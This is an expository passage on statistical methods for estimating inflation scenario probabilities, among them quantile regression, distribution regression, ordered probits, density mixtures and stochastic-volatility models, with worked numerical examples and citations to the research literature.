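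Banerjee, Contreras and colleagues (2020), in *Inflation at risk in advanced and emerging market economies*, applied the method to inflation in 43 economies, with the median as a fifth quantile. They calculated the chance of deflation from the fitted curves and compared it with the chance implied by the prices of inflation options, contracts that pay out if inflation passes a stated level. For the euro area in 2015 and 2016, both gave about 15% to 20%. For the United States, the model's probability rose in those years while the options-based one stayed low. The euro area agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Banerjee and colleagues also fitted a skewed t to the options data to fill in levels that nobody traded. Option prices also include a reward for bearing risk, so they are not pure probabilities.

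The method is now close to standard. The International Monetary Fund offers it in an Excel toolkit, and *FARS* (Bellocca, Garrón and colleagues, 2025) implements it in a free package for the statistical language R.

Adrian, one of its originators, has since pointed out an inconsistency. The usual quantile regression makes every quantile a linear function of the predictors, and Adrian, Sasaki and Wang prove that if this holds all the way into the tail, ν must be the same whatever the predictors are. With linear quantiles, each quantile halfway between two economic situations is the average of the quantiles in those situations. Far enough out, the situation with the fatter tail dominates the average, so the halfway case has an equally fat tail, as does every other case in between. The skewed-t fit nevertheless estimates a new ν every quarter. This hardly matters for the chance of inflation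 above 4% when the 95% quantile is 3.8%, but it could matter a lot for the chance of inflation above 10%.

### One peak or several

A skewed t always has a single peak, which is a limitation when inflation could go one of two ways. Suppose inflation is equally likely to follow either of two normal distributions, one centred on 0.5% and the other on 3.5%, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles are then −0.14, 0.5, 3.5 and 4.14. The table compares the true probabilities with those from the normal curve that best fits these four quantiles and those from straight lines through 19 quantiles.

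| | Below 0% | 1% to 3% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| Best-fitting normal curve | 8% | 51% | 8% |
| Straight lines, 19 quantiles | 8% | 16% | 8% |

The single-peaked curve gets both tails right but overstates the probability of on-target inflation more than threefold, because it peaks where there should be a valley. Straight lines through only the original four quantiles would give 33% for the target band, so estimating more quantiles is part of the remedy. More quantiles are little help with a skewed t, because it isn't flexible enough to fit them.

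Mitchell and colleagues found something similar in the output-growth data used in *Vulnerable Growth*. They kept the same predictors, current growth and an index of financial conditions, but replaced the skewed t with straight lines through 19 quantiles. For the calm year 2005, the two methods gave broadly similar shapes. For 2008, the straight-line densities had several peaks, while the skewed t had one peak and a long lower tail. The average outcome in the worst 5% of the distribution was nearly the same under both methods throughout 1973 to 2015. A forecaster interested only in the risk of a deep recession could therefore have used the skewed t with little loss of accuracy, but its probability of growth in some middle range could have been quite inaccurate.

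The peaks may not be real, because noise can push neighbouring quantiles together, which produces a peak. Mitchell and colleagues checked for this by simulating data from distributions with one, two and three peaks. False peaks were a problem with samples of 25 observations but had practically disappeared once samples exceeded 50. With two true peaks and 100 observations, the straight-line density was far closer to the truth than the skewed t. Its Kullback–Leibler distance from the truth, which is zero for a perfect fit, was 0.03, against 0.30 for the skewed t. With 1,000 observations, the distance was zero for the straight-line density and 0.31 for the skewed t. When the true distribution had a single peak, the two methods did about equally well.

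However, these simulations used no predictors, whereas the 2008 peaks depend on an index of financial conditions. Tests rejected a single peak much more often when the model included this index. Mitchell and colleagues call it a weak predictor and suspect that small movements in it can cause larger changes in the shape of the distribution. The evidence for several peaks was also weaker in forecasts that used only earlier data. With more predictors, the densities for recessions looked perhaps a little more symmetrical, but some of the extra peaks remained.

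Others doubt that such shapes are common or measurable. Bellocca and colleagues acknowledge that the straight-line method does better with several peaks but call that an "unlikely case". Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2020) concluded that features of the growth distribution other than its mean are poorly estimated, which applies to the skew of a skewed t as much as to a second peak. For inflation, a sensible precaution is to compute the target probability both ways. If a skewed t gives 50% and straight lines give 45%, the choice matters little. A gap as wide as the one in the table would justify checking the individual quantiles and looking for an economic reason to expect two outcomes, such as a trade dispute that might or might not be settled.

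### When quantiles cross

Quantile regression fits each quantile separately, and nothing in the procedure keeps them in order. Suppose the only predictor is current inflation, x, and the two lowest fitted lines are:

- 5% quantile: −1.2 + 0.4x
- 10% quantile: 0 + 0.1x

When current inflation is 2%, these give −0.4 and 0.2, the figures in the earlier example. The lines meet at x = 4. When current inflation is 6%, the 5% quantile is 1.2 and the 10% quantile is 0.6. The forecast then gives a 5% chance of inflation below 1.2% and a 10% chance of inflation below 0.6%, so the probability of inflation between 0.6% and 1.2% is F(1.2) − F(0.6) = 5% − 10%, or −5%.

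Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere. The crossing matters only if it happens at values the predictor actually takes, which is most likely in unusual times, when people pay most attention to the tails.

The simplest repair is to sort the fitted quantiles. In ascending order, 0.6 becomes the 5% quantile and 1.2 the 10% quantile, and the band between them has a probability of 5%. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, call this method rearrangement and show that it is equivalent to simulation, in which one repeatedly picks a probability at random between 0 and 1, reads off its fitted quantile, and takes the distribution of the results. F(x) is then the share of results at or below x, so it can never fall as x rises.

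They also proved that the sorted curve is never further from the true quantile curve than the original was. If the true quantiles in the example are 0.5 and 1.0, the original estimates of 1.2 and 0.6 miss by 0.7 and 0.4 points, and the sorted ones by 0.1 and 0.2. The guarantee applies to the curve as a whole, and a sorted forecast can still be badly wrong. If the true quantiles are −0.5 and 0, the sorted estimates are still more than a point too high, and the forecast probability of deflation is below 5% when it should be 10%.

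Crossing can therefore be a sign that the straight lines are wrong. A little crossing may come from chance errors in a small sample, but the lines are definitely wrong if the quantiles would cross even with unlimited data. In that case, Chernozhukov and colleagues advise using more flexible equations instead of relying on sorting. They suggest checking whether the sorted curve stays within the confidence region around the original one.

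Banerjee and colleagues instead ruled out crossing from the start, with a model in which the predictors can shift and stretch the distribution but the same shift and stretch apply to every quantile. The quantiles then stay in order as long as the stretch is positive. However, the basic shape of the distribution can't change, so the model loses part of what makes quantile regression attractive.

Pfarrhofer used a more elaborate repair, a Gaussian-process regression that adjusts each quantile using information from the others. His estimation method assigns a complete distribution, an asymmetric Laplace, to the errors of each quantile's equation, so the equation for the 5% quantile also implies a 10% quantile. The 19 equations together give 19 estimates of every quantile. The repaired quantile is a weighted average of these estimates, with less weight on those from equations for more distant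 quantiles.

With the two crossed quantiles and a Laplace scale of 0.1 for both equations, the estimates are:

| | 5% quantile | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| From the 5% equation | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| From the 10% equation | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Equal-weighted average | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Each row is in the right order, and so is the average. Equal weights average more than necessary, since any weight up to about 57% on a quantile's own equation would also prevent crossing. Pfarrhofer averaged only as much as he needed to, choosing the smallest bandwidth (which here sets how quickly the weights decline with distance) that kept all the quantiles in order, either separately for each date or once for the whole period.

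The repair made very little difference to accuracy. Pfarrhofer scored his more flexible quantile models of US inflation relative to a stochastic-volatility benchmark set at 1, with lower scores better. At a one-year horizon, the unrepaired versions scored between 0.98 and 1.02 and the repaired ones between 0.98 and 1.03. At three years, both groups ranged from 0.93 to 0.95. In a few cases an unrepaired version scored best. These scores average the errors over 19 quantiles, so two neighbouring quantiles in the wrong order barely affect them. A scenario probability whose threshold lies between those two quantiles is more sensitive to the wrong order, and Pfarrhofer computed his scenario probabilities only from repaired quantiles.

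## Models that estimate the probabilities directly

Draws and quantiles describe the whole distribution of inflation, and a forecaster can calculate the chance of deflation from it. A forecaster who wants only that chance can estimate it directly, by relating whether prices fell in each past quarter to the economic conditions that came before.

### One equation for each threshold

Distribution regression does this for any threshold y. The forecaster codes each past quarter as 1 if inflation turned out at or below y and as 0 otherwise, then fits the equation:

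P(inflation ≤ y) = Φ(a(y) + b(y)x)

Here x is a predictor whose value the forecaster already knows, and Φ is the standard normal CDF, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. This is a probit equation. A logit equation uses the logistic curve instead and usually gives similar probabilities. The forecaster chooses the coefficients that maximize the probability of the observed ones and zeros.

Suppose the threshold is 0%, the predictor is current inflation, and the estimates are a = −0.533 and b = −0.4. If current inflation is 2%, the chance of deflation is Φ(−1.333), or 9.1%, as in the worked example. If current inflation is 0%, the chance is 30%. This one equation is enough to estimate the chance of deflation, but estimating the chance of on-target inflation takes two, at 1% and 3%, because that probability is F(3) − F(1). Equations at many closely spaced thresholds trace out the whole CDF.

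An ordinary linear regression would give the same numbers if expected inflation were 0.8 + 0.6x and the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance of inflation at or below y would then be Φ((y − 0.8 − 0.6x)/1.5), so the threshold would affect only the intercept, and the slope would be −0.4 at every threshold. Distribution regression lets the slope differ between thresholds, so a predictor can strongly affect the chance of inflation above 4% without affecting the chance of deflation.

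Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2009), in *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions*, worked out the statistical theory for a continuum of thresholds. They note that neither distribution regression nor quantile regression is a special case of the other, so one can't choose between them on generality. Distribution regression works better when many outcomes share the same value, as in their wage data. It also gives the chance of deflation directly, but finding the 5% quantile requires inverting the fitted CDF.

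### Keeping the probabilities in order

Separate equations can contradict one another, just as separately fitted quantiles can cross. Suppose x is now the annual rate of energy-price inflation, in percent, and the estimates are:

- F(3) = Φ(0.667 − 0.01x)
- F(4) = Φ(1.333 − 0.03x)

With energy prices flat, the models give a 74.8% probability that inflation is below 3% and a 90.9% probability that it is below 4%. With energy prices rising at 40%, these probabilities are 60.5% and 55.3%, which implies a probability of about −5% for inflation between 3% and 4%.

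Sorting, the repair already described for quantiles, swaps the two values and makes the band's probability +5%. Isotonic regression replaces values that are out of order with their average, so both become 57.9% and the band's probability becomes zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues prefer sorting when the true curve is steep, because averaging flattens it. *Semiparametric Distribution Regression with Instruments and Monotonicity* (2022) notes that isotonic regression is easier to compute, though statisticians know more about the large-sample behaviour of sorting.

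A random forest avoids the problem. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses one to forecast inflation up to 12 months ahead. The forest weights each past month by how closely conditions then resembled conditions now. The chance of deflation is the total weight of the months that were followed by deflation. Raising the inflation threshold can only add months to that total, so the CDF never falls. However, the forest gives no probability to inflation higher than any in its data.

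### Coefficients that change over time

With fixed coefficients, a given rise in energy prices has the same effect on the equation in 1985 as in 2022. Wang and colleagues relaxed this in their model of US inflation:

P(πₜ₊ₕ ≤ y) = Φ(xₜ′β(y,t)), with β(y,t) = β(y,t−1) + a random change

The coefficients follow a random walk, so each quarter's values are the previous quarter's plus a random step. The predictors, xₜ, are a constant, past inflation, five-year inflation expectations, unemployment, energy prices, food prices, financial conditions, the Federal Reserve's interest rate and output growth. The thresholds are 0.1 points apart across the range of observed inflation. A range of ten points therefore requires 100 thresholds and, with nine coefficients at each, 900 coefficients per quarter.

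Wang and colleagues keep the probabilities in order during estimation instead of sorting them afterwards. Their simulation handles one threshold at a time, drawing the slopes freely and then drawing the intercepts only from values that keep each fitted probability between those at the neighbouring thresholds. At least one coefficient, such as the intercept, must be able to change over time, because fixed coefficients would be too few to satisfy a new set of constraints every quarter.

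They first estimated the model on data from 1982 to 1999, then extended the sample quarter by quarter to 2024. For headline inflation one quarter ahead, the chance of deflation stayed below 20% in stable times but passed 50% in some quarters of the major downturns. The chance of inflation above 4% was around 30% before the 2008 recession and had fallen below 10% by 2021. It peaked near 90% in 2022 and has since fallen to about 30%.

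The chance of core inflation below 1% reached 40% in the 2008–09 recession and 60% in the pandemic. Wang and colleagues call this deflation risk too, although prices may still be rising. The chance of core inflation above 3% also peaked near 90% in 2022 but was still 60% at the end of 2024.

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because each refers to a single quarter. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the size of the misses, both risks were negligible outside the crises. The fall below 10% by 2021 is more worrying, since a surge in prices followed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is slightly late in detecting some extremes.

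They also changed one predictor at a time for each quarter from 2015 to 2024. Adding or subtracting 10 points of energy-price inflation hardly affected the chance of deflation but clearly changed the chance of inflation above 4%. Adding 10 points had a larger effect than subtracting 10 in most quarters, but a smaller one in 2021 and 2022. A one-point change in unemployment had almost no effect on the upper tail and very little on the lower one.

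### One index with several cut-offs

An ordered probit has far fewer coefficients. It assumes a hidden index, βx plus a standard normal error, and two cut-offs, c₁ and c₂. Inflation is low if the index falls below c₁, high if it rises above c₂, and in the middle band otherwise:

- low: Φ(c₁ − βx)
- middle: Φ(c₂ − βx) − Φ(c₁ − βx)
- high: 1 − Φ(c₂ − βx)

The three probabilities always add up to one, and none can be negative.

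In this example, the cut-offs are −1.333 and 1.333, corresponding to inflation of 0% and 4%, and x is energy-price inflation, with β = 0.03. The table compares this model with two separate equations in which energy prices affect only the 4% threshold.

| | Below 0% | 0% to 4% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices flat, either model | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Energy prices up 20%, ordered probit | 3% | 74% | 23% |
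| Energy prices up 20%, separate equations | 9% | 68% | 23% |

The ordered probit cuts the chance of deflation by two thirds, whether or not the data support that. Each predictor has a single coefficient that shifts all the thresholds alike, so anything that makes high inflation more likely must make deflation less likely. This conflicts with what Wang and colleagues found for energy prices. It also means the model cannot represent an event that raises both risks at once, as they think the pandemic did in early 2020.

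One remedy is to let the width of the distribution depend on another predictor, such as a measure of uncertainty. If uncertainty multiplies the standard deviation of the error by 1.5, both tail probabilities in the top row rise from 9% to 19%.

Iqbal and Silvia (2016), in *Does Deflation Threaten the Global Economy?*, used ordered probits to forecast inflation six months ahead. Their predictors were bond yields, unemployment, share prices and an index of leading indicators. With data up to mid-2015, they put the probability of "deflationary pressure" at 60% for the United States, where it meant inflation below 1.5%, and at 99% for the world, where it meant inflation below 3.9%. Inflation below these thresholds need not be deflation. In the normal example, the chance of inflation below 1.5% is 37%, four times the chance of actual deflation. Iqbal and Silvia recommend reading their probabilities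 as qualitative signals.

### Mixtures that depend on the economy

Schröder (2025), in *Mixing it up*, estimates the whole density in one step. His density regression is a weighted average of normal distributions:

f(y) = Σ w_c(x) × N(y; xβ_c, σ_c²)

Each normal distribution has its own variance and its own mean, which depends on the predictors x. The weights w_c also depend on x. A logit equation gives the probability of the first distribution, another divides the remaining probability between the second distribution and the rest, and so on, up to five distributions in his application. One can think of each distribution as a regime whose probability depends on current conditions.

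Suppose there are two regimes. In the calm regime, inflation has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so the chance of inflation above 4% is 2.3%. In the high-inflation regime, the mean is 5% and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, so the chance is 74.8%. If the high-inflation regime has a weight of 10%, the overall chance is 0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 74.8%, or 9.5%. If commodity prices jump and the weight rises to 50%, the overall chance becomes 38.5%.

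This approach is less direct than distribution regression because the estimation doesn't target any particular threshold. But it always produces a proper density, so no band can have a negative probability, and the forecaster can compute the probability of any band without simulation or smoothing.

The density can also have several peaks. The model's year-ahead forecast of US core inflation for the first quarter of 2022 had a small peak near the Federal Reserve's 2% target and a much larger one near the actual rate. Forecasts from a quantile regression and a stochastic-volatility model with the same information were both centred near 2%. The result is impressive, but it is a single forecast, and Schröder reports that the gains in accuracy over the whole sample were more local.

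### Splitting a change among its causes

A policymaker who learns that the chance of inflation above 4% has risen from 9% to 33% will want to know why. In a linear forecast, each predictor contributes its coefficient times its change. Probabilities aren't linear in the predictors, so the effect of one predictor depends on the values of the others.

In the probit example, suppose higher energy prices add 0.3 to the index and higher inflation expectations add 0.6. The chance of inflation above 4% is then:

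- neither change: 9.1%
- energy prices only: 15.1%
- expectations only: 23.2%
- both: 33.2%

Energy prices add 6.0 points if they change first and 10.1 if they change second. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. It attributes 8.0 points to energy prices and 16.1 to expectations, which together account for the whole rise of 24.1 points.

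Ten predictors, the number in Schröder's dataset, can enter in more than 3.6 million orders, so he samples them. To find the contribution of one predictor to the probability of one band, his algorithm:

1. Picks a random order of the predictors and a random past date.
2. Starts from the predictor values on that past date and replaces those that come earlier in the order with today's values.
3. Computes the band's probability twice, with the chosen predictor at its past value and at today's value, and records the difference.
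4. Repeats this many times (1,000 in his application) and averages the differences.

The contributions explain the gap between today's probability and its historical average. They add up to this gap only approximately when sampling is used, although Schröder found the error negligible in simulations.

Wang and colleagues also used Shapley values and found that the chance of deflation and the chance of inflation above 4% had different causes. In 2008 the chance of deflation rose mainly because output growth collapsed and energy and food inflation fell. From 2009, low past inflation kept it high. Energy prices caused the brief rises in the chance of inflation above 4% in 2008 and 2011. They were also the main influence on that chance from 2021, with smaller contributions from food prices, expectations and low interest rates.

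The finding that energy prices hardly affect deflation comes from changes of 10 points between 2015 and 2024. Energy prices fell much more sharply in late 2008, which may explain why they played a role in the deflation risk that year.

Shapley values describe how a model uses its predictors, which is not necessarily how the economy works. In Wang and colleagues' results, low interest rates added to the risk of deflation after 2009 and to the risk of excessive inflation from 2021. Low rates hardly cause deflation; central banks cut rates when inflation is weak, so low rates are partly a symptom of weak inflation. Replacing predictors one at a time can also create combinations that never occur, such as booming output with very high unemployment.

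The attribution also depends on the model. For the early-2022 forecast, commodity prices and past inflation shifted probability towards higher inflation in both of Schröder's models. This effect was much weaker in the quantile regression, where monetary policy and expectations had the opposite effect.

### Is the direct estimate better?

Wang and colleagues cite Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who warned against solving a more general problem as a step towards a specific one. The case for direct estimation follows this advice. A model fitted to the whole distribution may be less accurate at 0% because it must also fit the many observations around 2%.

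Weather forecasters have tested this more cleanly than economists. In *Extending extended logistic regression for ensemble post-processing*, Messner, Mayr and colleagues (2013) forecast wind speed and rainfall in Paris and Vienna with the same model fitted in two ways, either to the probabilities at up to nine thresholds or to the exact measurements. Fitting to the thresholds mostly gave slightly better probabilities for the bands between them, while fitting to the measurements gave better full distributions. The threshold version did badly on very heavy rain in Vienna, above its highest threshold, until they added a higher one.

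That supports Vapnik's advice, but only for a model with four coefficients. Separate equations for each threshold, with 27 coefficients in total for wind speed, mostly did worse. Short records also reduced their accuracy the most. With only 50 days of data, their wind forecasts were worse than the weather model's unadjusted output.

Inflation forecasters usually have a sample closer in size to the 50 days than to the almost three years of daily data that Messner and colleagues had. Wang and colleagues' first estimation period contains 72 quarters. An event that happens 5% of the time would occur three or four times in that period, but each equation has nine coefficients. If the event never occurred, the best-fitting probit would give it a probability of zero. In Wang and colleagues' forecast comparison, distribution regression with fixed coefficients predicted headline inflation less well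 than ordinary linear regression.

Coding outcomes as yes or no also throws away information. Inflation of 0.1% and inflation of 8% both count as "no deflation", though the first was a near miss. Bakhshi, McArdle and colleagues (2012), in *Let Continuous Outcome Variables Remain Continuous*, calculated that to detect an effect, a yes-or-no regression needs 1.6 to 7 times as many observations as a regression on the continuous outcome when the event happens half the time, and 8 to 24 times as many when it happens 10% of the time. These figures assume a particular skewed distribution, and in their simulations the loss was small in one tail and more than twelvefold in the other. In real data on the weight of 14,176 Iranian women, coding each woman as obese or not made the confidence intervals more than two and a half times as wide.

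The alternative is to estimate the mean and standard deviation and calculate the probability from them. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* describes this method in medicine, where doctors may want to know the share of babies born under 2,500 grams. The next table applies it to 100 independent quarters of inflation drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5.

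| | Below 0% | Below −2% |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| Standard error from counting events | 2.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard error from mean and standard deviation | 2.3 points | 0.2 points |

Counting would need 1.6 times as many quarters at 0%, and more than six times as many at −2%, to match the precision of the bottom row.

But this advantage depends on having the right distribution. If inflation followed the fat-tailed distribution from the first table, with the same mean and standard deviation, the true chance of deflation would be 5.2%. The normal formula would give 9.1%, and more data would not correct the error. The estimate from counting would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points after 100 quarters and would get closer to the true chance as the record grew. Direct estimation therefore makes most sense when the threshold is close enough to the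 centre for the event to be fairly common and the forecaster doubts the shape of the distribution.

A probit for inflation above 4% doesn't give the probability of inflation above 3.5%, so the forecaster has to estimate a new equation if the target range changes. Using a fine grid of thresholds avoids this, but it amounts to estimating the whole distribution. A single probit is still a quick way to check a larger model. If the model gives a 9% chance of deflation and the probit gives 20%, the forecaster should look first at how many deflations were in the probit's estimation sample, and then at the shape of the model's lower tail.

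## How stochastic-volatility models shape the tails

In a stochastic-volatility model, the chance of deflation can rise because average inflation is expected to fall or because shocks are getting larger. The standard versions give symmetrical distributions one quarter ahead, but the two tails can still change very differently over the years.

### A drifting trend and a changing variance

The best-known version for inflation is the unobserved-component model that Stock and Watson published in 2007. It splits inflation into a trend, which drifts, and a shock, which lasts one quarter. Neither appears in the data separately, hence the name. The model has three parts:

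- inflation: πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ, where the shock ηₜ is normal with variance σ²(η,t)
- trend: τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where the step εₜ is normal with variance σ²(ε,t)
- each log-variance: ln σ²ₜ = ln σ²ₜ₋₁ + vₜ, where vₜ is normal with variance γ

The mean forecast for every future quarter is today's estimate of the trend. Modelling the logarithms of the variances keeps the variances positive and makes their changes proportional. With γ = 0.2, the value Stock and Watson used, a typical quarterly step raises a standard deviation by about 25% or cuts it by about 20%.

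Both variances can change in this version. In Stock and Watson's estimates for the US GDP price index, trend steps were large from the 1970s to 1983 and small from the 1990s, while the size of the one-quarter shocks hardly changed. They also fitted a simpler model, with constant variances, separately to the periods before and after the start of 1984. Between the two periods, the expected squared error of a forecast of inflation over the coming year fell from 1.99 to 0.35, and the part due to future trend steps fell from 1.57 to 0.13. If the forecast is 2% and the errors are normal, the chance of falling prices over the year is 7.8% in the earlier period and 0.04% in the later one.

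Other versions restrict how the trend and the variances can move. Chan (2015), in *The Stochastic Volatility in Mean Model with Time-Varying Parameters*, keeps the variance of the trend steps constant. In his model, the shock's log-variance returns to a long-run average, but so slowly that about half of any gap remains after 18 quarters. Pfarrhofer lets the shock's log-variance follow a random walk and uses a prior that holds the trend almost still in quiet periods but allows sudden breaks.

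The choice matters because only the trend steps accumulate. The next table gives the chance of deflation in a single future quarter when the trend is 2% today. The standard deviation is initially 0.3 for the trend steps and 1 for the one-quarter shock, and then one of the two doubles permanently.

| | Next quarter | Twelve quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Trend steps twice as large | 4.3% | 19.3% |
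| Shocks twice as large | 16.1% | 18.7% |

More volatile shocks raise the chance of deflation immediately, while a more volatile trend barely affects it next quarter but matters just as much three years ahead. A model that holds the trend's variance constant can therefore miss the kind of change in long-horizon risk that Stock and Watson found.

### Simulating one forecast

Future volatility is itself random in these models, so each draw of inflation needs its own draw of volatility. In the version with a constant trend variance, one draw for next quarter might go as follows:

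1. Pick one set of parameters and current values from the Bayesian estimates, say a trend of 2.1%, a standard deviation of 0.3 for the trend steps and 1 for the shock.
2. Draw the change in the shock's log-variance, say +0.4. This multiplies the variance by 1.49 and raises the standard deviation to 1.22.
3. Draw the trend step, say half a standard deviation downwards, or −0.15. The new trend is 1.95%.
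4. Draw the shock, say 1.8 standard deviations below zero, which is −2.20. Inflation is 1.95 − 2.20, or −0.25%.

This draw counts as deflation. With the same random numbers but no change in volatility, inflation would have been +0.15%.

For a longer horizon, the computer repeats steps 2 to 4 for each additional quarter, carrying forward the new trend and volatility but not the shock. It then returns to step 1 for the next path.

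Leaving out step 2 would seriously understate the chance of deflation. Suppose the trend stays at 2%, the shock has a standard deviation of 1 today, and γ is 0.2. If volatility stays at today's level, the chance of deflation four quarters from now is 2.3%. If volatility moves as the model assumes, the chance is 4.6%, even though volatility is as likely to fall as to rise. A typical rise over four quarters takes the standard deviation to 1.56 and the chance of deflation to 10%, while an equally likely fall lowers the chance by only about two points, to 0.1%.

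Step 1 matters too, because the forecaster can't observe today's volatility and has to infer it from recent surprises. *Macroeconomic and Financial Risks* (Caldara, Scotti and Zhong, 2021) found that, in a model of US output growth and corporate credit spreads, fixing the parameters and volatilities at their average estimates reduced the standard deviation of the growth forecasts by about 10%. For inflation with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a cut of that size would lower the chance of deflation from 9.1% to 6.9%.

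They also found that volatility estimated with hindsight misrepresents what a forecaster would have known at the time. When estimated on the full record to 2019, their model showed uncertainty about growth dropping straight after the recession of 1981–82, but with only the data available at the time, it showed a gradual decline. A chart of volatility estimated from the full record is therefore a poor guide to the scenario probabilities the model would have given at each date.

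### What volatility does to the three scenarios

The table compares forecast distributions for inflation, all with a mean of 2%. The standard deviation is 1, 2, or equally likely to be either. The last row is a normal distribution with the same variance as the mixture, 2.5.

| | Below 0% | 1% to 3% | Above 4% | Above 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 2.3% | 68% | 2.3% | below 0.01% |
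| Standard deviation 2 | 15.9% | 38% | 15.9% | 0.62% |
| Even mixture of 1 and 2 | 9.1% | 53% | 9.1% | 0.31% |
| Normal, same variance as the mixture | 10.3% | 47% | 10.3% | 0.08% |

Doubling the standard deviation while keeping the mean forecast the same makes deflation and excessive inflation each seven times as likely. The probability of on-target inflation falls by 30 percentage points. Of these, 27 go to the two tails and 3 to the ranges between the scenarios.

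Uncertainty about volatility fattens the tails but lowers the chance of exceeding a moderate threshold such as 4%, as with the earlier fat-tailed distribution. The mixture and the normal distribution with the same variance give equal chances of exceeding about 4.6%, and the mixture's chance of exceeding 7% is about four times the normal's.

This comparison holds the variance fixed, which real forecasts rarely do. If a forecaster was sure that the standard deviation was 1 and then came to think it was equally likely to be 1 or 2, the forecast chance of inflation above 4% would rise from 2.3% to 9.1%.

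The basic model also widens both sides of the distribution after a large surprise in either direction, because the surprise raises the estimated size of shocks. Suppose a sudden fall in prices lowers the mean forecast from 2% to 1.5% and raises the standard deviation from 1 to 2 percentage points. The chance of deflation rises from 2.3% to 22.7%, which seems reasonable, but the chance of inflation above 4% also rises, from 2.3% to 10.6%, even though the surprise was a fall in prices. Pfarrhofer's estimates for the United States show this pattern in the recession after 2008, when the distribution from the unobserved-component model widened about equally upwards and downwards.

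### Symmetrical forecasts, lopsided risks

The two tails can move by different amounts when the mean and the volatility change at the same time. *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2022) gives the example of an economy that slows and then enters a recession. The growth forecast is normally distributed in both periods, but its mean falls from 0 to −2 and its standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. The 5% quantile drops from −1.65 to −5.29 because both changes lower it. The 95% quantile falls only from 1.65 to 1.29 because the higher standard deviation offsets most of the fall in the mean.

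Both forecasts in the growth example are symmetrical, but pooling them in equal parts gives a distribution with a clear negative skew (a coefficient of −0.69). The example therefore has only unconditional asymmetry, which appears when one looks across dates. A forecast that is itself skewed, given the information available on that date, has what economists call conditional asymmetry.

For inflation the pattern usually runs the other way, with higher inflation bringing more uncertainty. The table mirrors the growth example.

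| | Mean 2, s.d. 1 | Mean 4, s.d. 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 0.36% | 0.71% |
| 95% quantile | 3.64% | 7.29% |
| Probability below 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Probability of 1% to 3% | 68% | 24% |
| Probability above 4% | 2.3% | 50% |

The chance of deflation is the same in both columns because zero is two standard deviations below the mean in each. Someone who saw only a chart of the two tail probabilities over time, with one flat and the other rising sharply, might conclude that the forecasts were skewed.

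A model needs some way to produce these joint movements. Carriero and colleagues used a vector autoregression, which predicts several variables at once, each from the recent values of all of them. Theirs has US output growth, unemployment, inflation, the Federal Reserve's interest rate and an index of financial conditions, with four quarterly lags:

yₜ = Π₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Π₄yₜ₋₄ + A⁻¹Λₜ^½ εₜ

The vector yₜ contains the five variables, and the matrices Π their coefficients. A⁻¹ lets a shock to one variable affect others in the same quarter. Λₜ contains five variances whose logarithms change randomly over time. These changes can be correlated, so all five variables can become more volatile at once.

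The model assumes that shocks to the variables are independent of shocks to their volatilities, so its forecast distributions one quarter ahead are symmetric. Even so, estimated downside risk varied more over time than upside risk for growth, and the reverse was true for inflation. Growth has tended to be more volatile when it was weak (the correlation between growth and its estimated volatility was −0.26), and the estimates reflect this pattern even though the model does not impose it.

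Caldara, Scotti and Zhong compared the average growth outcome in the worst 5% of each forecast with the average in the best 5% to tell whether changes in the mean or the volatility were moving the tails. The correlation between the two averages would be close to 1 if only the mean changed, because they would move in the same direction, and close to −1 if only the volatility changed, because they would move in opposite directions. For growth one quarter ahead it was −0.08, so both the mean and the volatility must have mattered.

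Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026), in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, fitted a model with seven common factors to 116 monthly US series, allowing the level of each factor and its volatility to affect each other. For most price series, the mean and volatility were positively correlated, and the upper tail moved more than the lower one. But the balance of inflation risk changed over time, leaning upwards in the 1970s and in 2021–22, and downwards in 2008–09.

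### Adding skewness to a single forecast

Several extensions make the forecast itself skewed. Chan's model does so by letting volatility enter the equation for inflation:

πₜ = τₜ + αₜ exp(hₜ) + ηₜ

Here hₜ is the log-variance of the shock ηₜ, so exp(hₜ) is its variance. The time-varying coefficient αₜ is the effect of that variance on the level of inflation. If αₜ is positive, the simulated draws with large shocks also have a high mean, which lengthens the upper tail.

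Suppose again that standard deviations of 1 and 2 are equally likely, and that α is 0.5. A trend of 0.75% then gives means of 1.25% in the calm case and 2.75% in the turbulent one, or 2% overall. The chance of inflation above 4% is 13.4%, compared with 9.1% when α is zero. The chance of deflation hardly changes, at 9.5%. Although 7% and −3% are equally far from the mean, the chance of inflation above 7% is 0.84% and the chance of inflation below −3% is 0.10%.

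In Chan's estimates for US consumer prices from 1948 to 2013, α was mostly between 0.5 and 2 before 1980. It fell sharply around the time that the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker began to fight inflation in earnest, and was near zero or negative afterwards. α had to be allowed to drift, because a model with a constant α fit no better than one that left volatility out of the equation, presumably because the constant averaged two periods with very different values of α.

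This is slightly at odds with the positive correlation between the level and volatility of prices in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*. That correlation is for 1976 to 2019 as a whole, and the high-inflation years at the start may account for much of it. A forecaster who fixed the link at its long-run average could easily have put too much upward skew into forecasts for the calm years.

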